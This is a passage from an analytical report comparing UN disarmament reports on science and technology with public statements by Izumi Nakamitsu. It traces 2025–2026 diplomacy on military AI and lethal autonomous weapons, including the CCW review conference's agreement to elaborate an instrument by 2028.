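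UNODA also made two mistakes in describing these developments in the 2025 edition. It dated resolution 79/239 to 12 December 2024, but its own website and A/80/78 give 24 December. More seriously, it wrote that states held "open informal negotiations" on autonomous weapons on 12 and 13 May 2025. The Assembly had arranged those meetings in resolution 79/62, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The text UNODA quotes on its page for the meetings calls them "open informal consultations", meant to improve understanding of the issues. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), the resolution contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. The word "negotiations" could easily lead a reader to conclude that those states had given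 way.

Guterres proposed a dedicated process on military AI, but UNODA reports that the General Assembly agreed only to informal exchanges in Geneva, in resolution 80/58 of December 2025. The United States voted against the resolution, though it had neither opposed the previous year's draft in committee nor abstained on it.

### The 2026 edition and the warning about encryption

The "Not started" entry on the United Nations progress page may date from before the August deadline, so UNODA may have issued the 2026 edition since, but no text has been found. It is therefore unclear how the Secretariat now treats AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Secretariat did not discuss them as a separate subject in 2024 or 2025. The closest it came to doing so was in the passage on language models that plan and run chemical experiments.

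In 2024, the Secretariat warned that attackers could repurpose AI such as language models to write malicious code, find weaknesses in computer systems, spread misinformation or "break existing encryption methods". It added that these risks are not unique to language models, although the models may increase them.

The warning about encryption is too vague to guide a government. The Secretariat named no algorithms and did not explain how or how soon a model might break one, so a reader could not tell which systems to replace first.

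The Secretariat gave far more space to quantum computers, which may eventually break widely used encryption. In 2025 it repeated the quantum warning but left out the one about AI. The usual defence against quantum computers is post-quantum cryptography, which the Secretariat called highly secure in 2024. That defence would not necessarily help against AI, which might find mathematical flaws in the new algorithms too.

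## What Nakamitsu has argued in public, compared with the reports

Nakamitsu speaks under her own name on many of the subjects that the science and technology reports cover. Most of the statements compared here date from October 2025 or later, after the Secretariat had issued all eight known editions.

### Her statements from 2020 to 2026

Nakamitsu shared the 2020 edition of the report at the Normandy forum, but the organisers, Normandy for Peace, quoted no comment from her on their page about it.

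Her fullest statement is a speech she gave in New York on 16 October 2025. Nakamitsu (2025), in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, was responding to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an independent group of experts that grew out of a 2023 summit on military AI. She recalled that AI was still fairly new to many states when the commission began. She praised five things in its report:

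- practical advice, including "much needed guidance" on the full life cycle of AI systems
- technical explanations that policymakers can follow
- "responsibility by design", which means building ethics and legal compliance into a system from the start
- red lines, including a ban on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously and a call to keep AI out of nuclear decision-making
- a proposal for a permanent dialogue on military AI, open to all states.

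In a targeting program, responsibility by design could mean deciding early in development what an officer must see before approving a strike. If designers leave this decision until the end, the program may not be able to show why it picked a particular building.

Read literally, the red line on targets would rule out any weapon in which AI chooses and attacks a target by itself, however accurate the weapon is. That is stricter than the two-tier approach, which would ban only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. But Nakamitsu was summarising the commission's work, and she asked states to consider which of its recommendations they could take forward at the UN, not to adopt all of them.

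She spent more time on nuclear weapons than on any other subject. She took "particular note" of the commission's call for a legally binding instrument to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control. She also repeated Guterres's view that people must control nuclear weapons until states eliminate them. She wanted states to raise the matter in every available forum, including the review process of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

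On 2 March 2026 she sent a video message to the CCW expert group. UNODA's *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message* (2026) records that she sent it but does not include her arguments.

She spoke to reporters that April, shortly before the NPT review conference. According to Citizen Portal's *UN official warns of erosion of arms control, rising proliferation risks* (2026), an automatically generated summary, she warned that the risk of nuclear weapons being used, including by mistake or miscalculation, was rising. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, had recently expired. She also said that states understood the need for guardrails on AI in nuclear command and that her office was supporting talks on it in Geneva and elsewhere, but she thought the NPT review might not deal with military AI directly. If the summary is accurate, she had become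 less hopeful about a forum she had urged states to use six months earlier.

In September 2026 she gave an interview to Newsweek Japan's *AIは戦争をどう変えるのか* ("How will AI change war?"). The magazine reports that she feels a strong sense of crisis because AI is advancing just as rivalry between great powers makes the world less secure. The magazine, not Nakamitsu, lists the advances as AI agents, possible artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and weapons that choose their own targets, so the list does not show which of these worries her most.

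### Five claims side by side

The table compares these statements with the science and technology reports, mainly the 2024 edition.

| Claim | The reports | Nakamitsu | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is outpacing the rules | 2018, 2020 and 2024: governance is not keeping up | 2026: alarm that AI is advancing amid great-power rivalry | Report |
| People should control the use of force | 2024: many states say weapons without human control may be unacceptable, but states disagree on how much control is necessary | 2025: praises red lines that include a ban on AI selecting and engaging targets autonomously | Report |
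| New technology shortens decision time | 2020: fast weapons leave less time to respond; 2024: so could AI in nuclear command | 2026: the risk of nuclear use by mistake or miscalculation is rising | Report |
| Governance should cover a system's whole life | 2024: no UN process does this for military AI; 2025: governments should intervene at every stage | 2025: guidance on the full life cycle is "much needed" | Report |
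| Industry should take part | 2024: UN bodies should keep encouraging companies and academics to take part | 2025: praises a commission of military practitioners, lawyers, ethicists and other experts | Report |

Nakamitsu's public remarks match the reports most closely on the life cycle. They match only weakly on decision time, because the summary of her April remarks does not link the danger of miscalculation to the speed of AI. In her October speech, she also did not call for companies to take part, although she mentioned Guterres's concern about the blurred line between civilian and military AI.

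The last column gives the order of these texts only. Nakamitsu took office a year before the first edition and has given many other speeches, so she may have made some of these points before they appeared in the reports.

### The call for binding rules

The reports differ most from the UN leadership's public position over a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a July 2023 policy brief, Guterres asked states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. The instrument would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others.

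The 2024 United Nations edition includes this call only by reference. In paragraph 99, Guterres described the coming Summit of the Future as an opportunity to act on emerging technologies and urged states "to act on the recommendations in my policy brief". The paragraph doesn't mention a treaty or the 2026 target, which are in the brief. Citing the brief let Guterres include his policy without asking governments that opposed a treaty to accept a report that openly argued for one.

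He was much more direct elsewhere. At the New York consultations of May 2025, he called for a binding instrument, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Inter Press Service's *Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he again asked for a ban in international law and argued that humans must always make some decisions, above all the decision to take a life.

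By November 2026 there was no time left to conclude a treaty that year. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reported that Guterres, in a message to the convention's review conference, urged states to move towards negotiating one, with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

Nakamitsu also goes beyond the reports, but more cautiously. In October 2025 the only binding instrument she mentioned was the commission's proposal on nuclear weapons. When the review conference ended, she cited Guterres's hopes for a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both times she pointed to someone else's proposal for binding rules without making her own argument. That fits her role, since she serves the Secretary-General and also has to run meetings for governments on both sides.

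### Whether the reports influenced her

In the October speech, Nakamitsu did not mention the science and technology series, although the 2025 edition had come out less than three months before. A direct citation would have been the clearest sign of influence. She repeatedly cited one other report by Guterres, A/80/78 on military AI, to support a permanent dialogue and to remind states of their obligations under disarmament agreements.

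That edition would have been of little use for her main subject, AI and nuclear weapons. The 2024 edition did cover it, in the chapter on convergence, and in her speech Nakamitsu warned of "the alarming potential convergence of AI with nuclear weapons". She may have taken the word "convergence" from the report, but her office often uses it anyway.

Other similarities are even weaker evidence because so many people make the same points. ABC News reported that after the review conference, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". This is almost exactly the reports' claim about technology and governance, but it doesn't show that Meyer had read them. The idea of governing AI over its whole life is also widespread. Bruun and colleagues found it in many of the proposals that states submitted for A/80/78.

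The reports and her speeches probably both draw on UNODA's staff, UNIDIR's research and Guterres's policy. Even A/80/78, the report she did cite, came from her own office.

An unusual claim or a mistake that Nakamitsu repeated from an edition would be better evidence of influence. The 2025 edition wrongly called the New York consultations "negotiations", but she did not mention those meetings in her speech. The evidence therefore supports a shared institutional position better than it supports influence in either direction.

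### The case against new rules

Some governments argue that existing law is enough. According to Bruun and colleagues, these governments want the CCW expert group to continue its technical discussions and clarify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, without moving to negotiations. Their argument has some force because attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from combatants are already illegal, so a ban on weapons that cannot make the distinction might add little.

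The weakness of this position is that governments read the existing law differently. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross think it already implies a requirement for human control and judgment. The United States considers these useful ways to comply with the law but not legal requirements. An army could therefore consider it lawful to launch a weapon that nobody can call back, while Austria might consider it a violation. States have discussed the subject for over a decade and still disagree, though more discussion could narrow the gap.

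The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Most states accepted it in 2025. India and Israel had reservations, partly because it was unclear whether the requirement would apply during design and deployment as well as use. India is also the main sponsor of the science and technology reports, so its support for regular information about new weapons does not imply support for new limits on them.

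States also disagreed about which weapons the rules should cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include only systems that identify, select and engage targets, because a wider definition might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to drop it, because a definition limited to lethal weapons might exempt those that injure people or destroy property.

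Military interest is also a factor. ABC News reported that Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop such weapons. Supporters of a treaty could adopt one without them, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The campaigner David Swanson told Inter Press Service that he favours this approach and expects small and medium-sized countries to sign first. Such a treaty might stigmatise the weapons but would not bind the countries most likely to build them.

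Another campaigner, Nick Mottern, thinks a treaty on autonomy would fail even if the major powers joined. He told the news agency that armed forces will always claim a human is in ultimate control, even when AI has found the target, selected the weapon and prepared the decision. He therefore wants to ban all weapons on drones. Such claims would make human control hard to enforce, but his ban would also cover armed drones that a pilot controls throughout an attack.

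Nakamitsu did not answer the argument from existing law in any of these statements. Her support for responsibility by design comes closest, but governments on both sides could accept it, since it would help armed forces comply with existing law. Guterres gave more of an answer in A/80/78, where he raised concerns about uncertainty over how international law applies to AI.

### The talks of 2026

In October 2025 Nakamitsu "especially" welcomed the idea of a permanent dialogue on military AI. That December the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which provided for only three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Bruun and colleagues point out that diplomats in Geneva had built up expertise during the long debate on autonomous weapons.

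UNODA organised the exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first meeting of this kind under UN auspices. The United States stayed away. Experts described systems already in use, including Maven, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgment and cause unnecessary civilian deaths. Some also warned about AI in nuclear command.

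The participants considered a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and information exchanges. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the meeting reached no consensus on what to do. Participants largely agreed that further talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly's autumn session.

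The CCW expert group was working to a separate deadline. Its mandate was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (UNODA 2025). In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that they were ready to move towards negotiations. That December, in resolution 80/57, the General Assembly called on the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with the United States and Israel voting against. A year earlier the United States had supported the equivalent resolution and Israel had abstained.

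The group finished on time. In den Bosch later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The question of negotiations then passed to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of that week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

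The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Geo News reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The talks ran until after four in the morning on 21 November before states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, much like the two-tier approach.

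NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) noted that the result could be binding or optional. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. She had some reason for the more hopeful view, since states had previously agreed only to formulate elements of an instrument and had now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But states missed Guterres's 2026 target, and any single state can still block a text in 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for a binding treaty.
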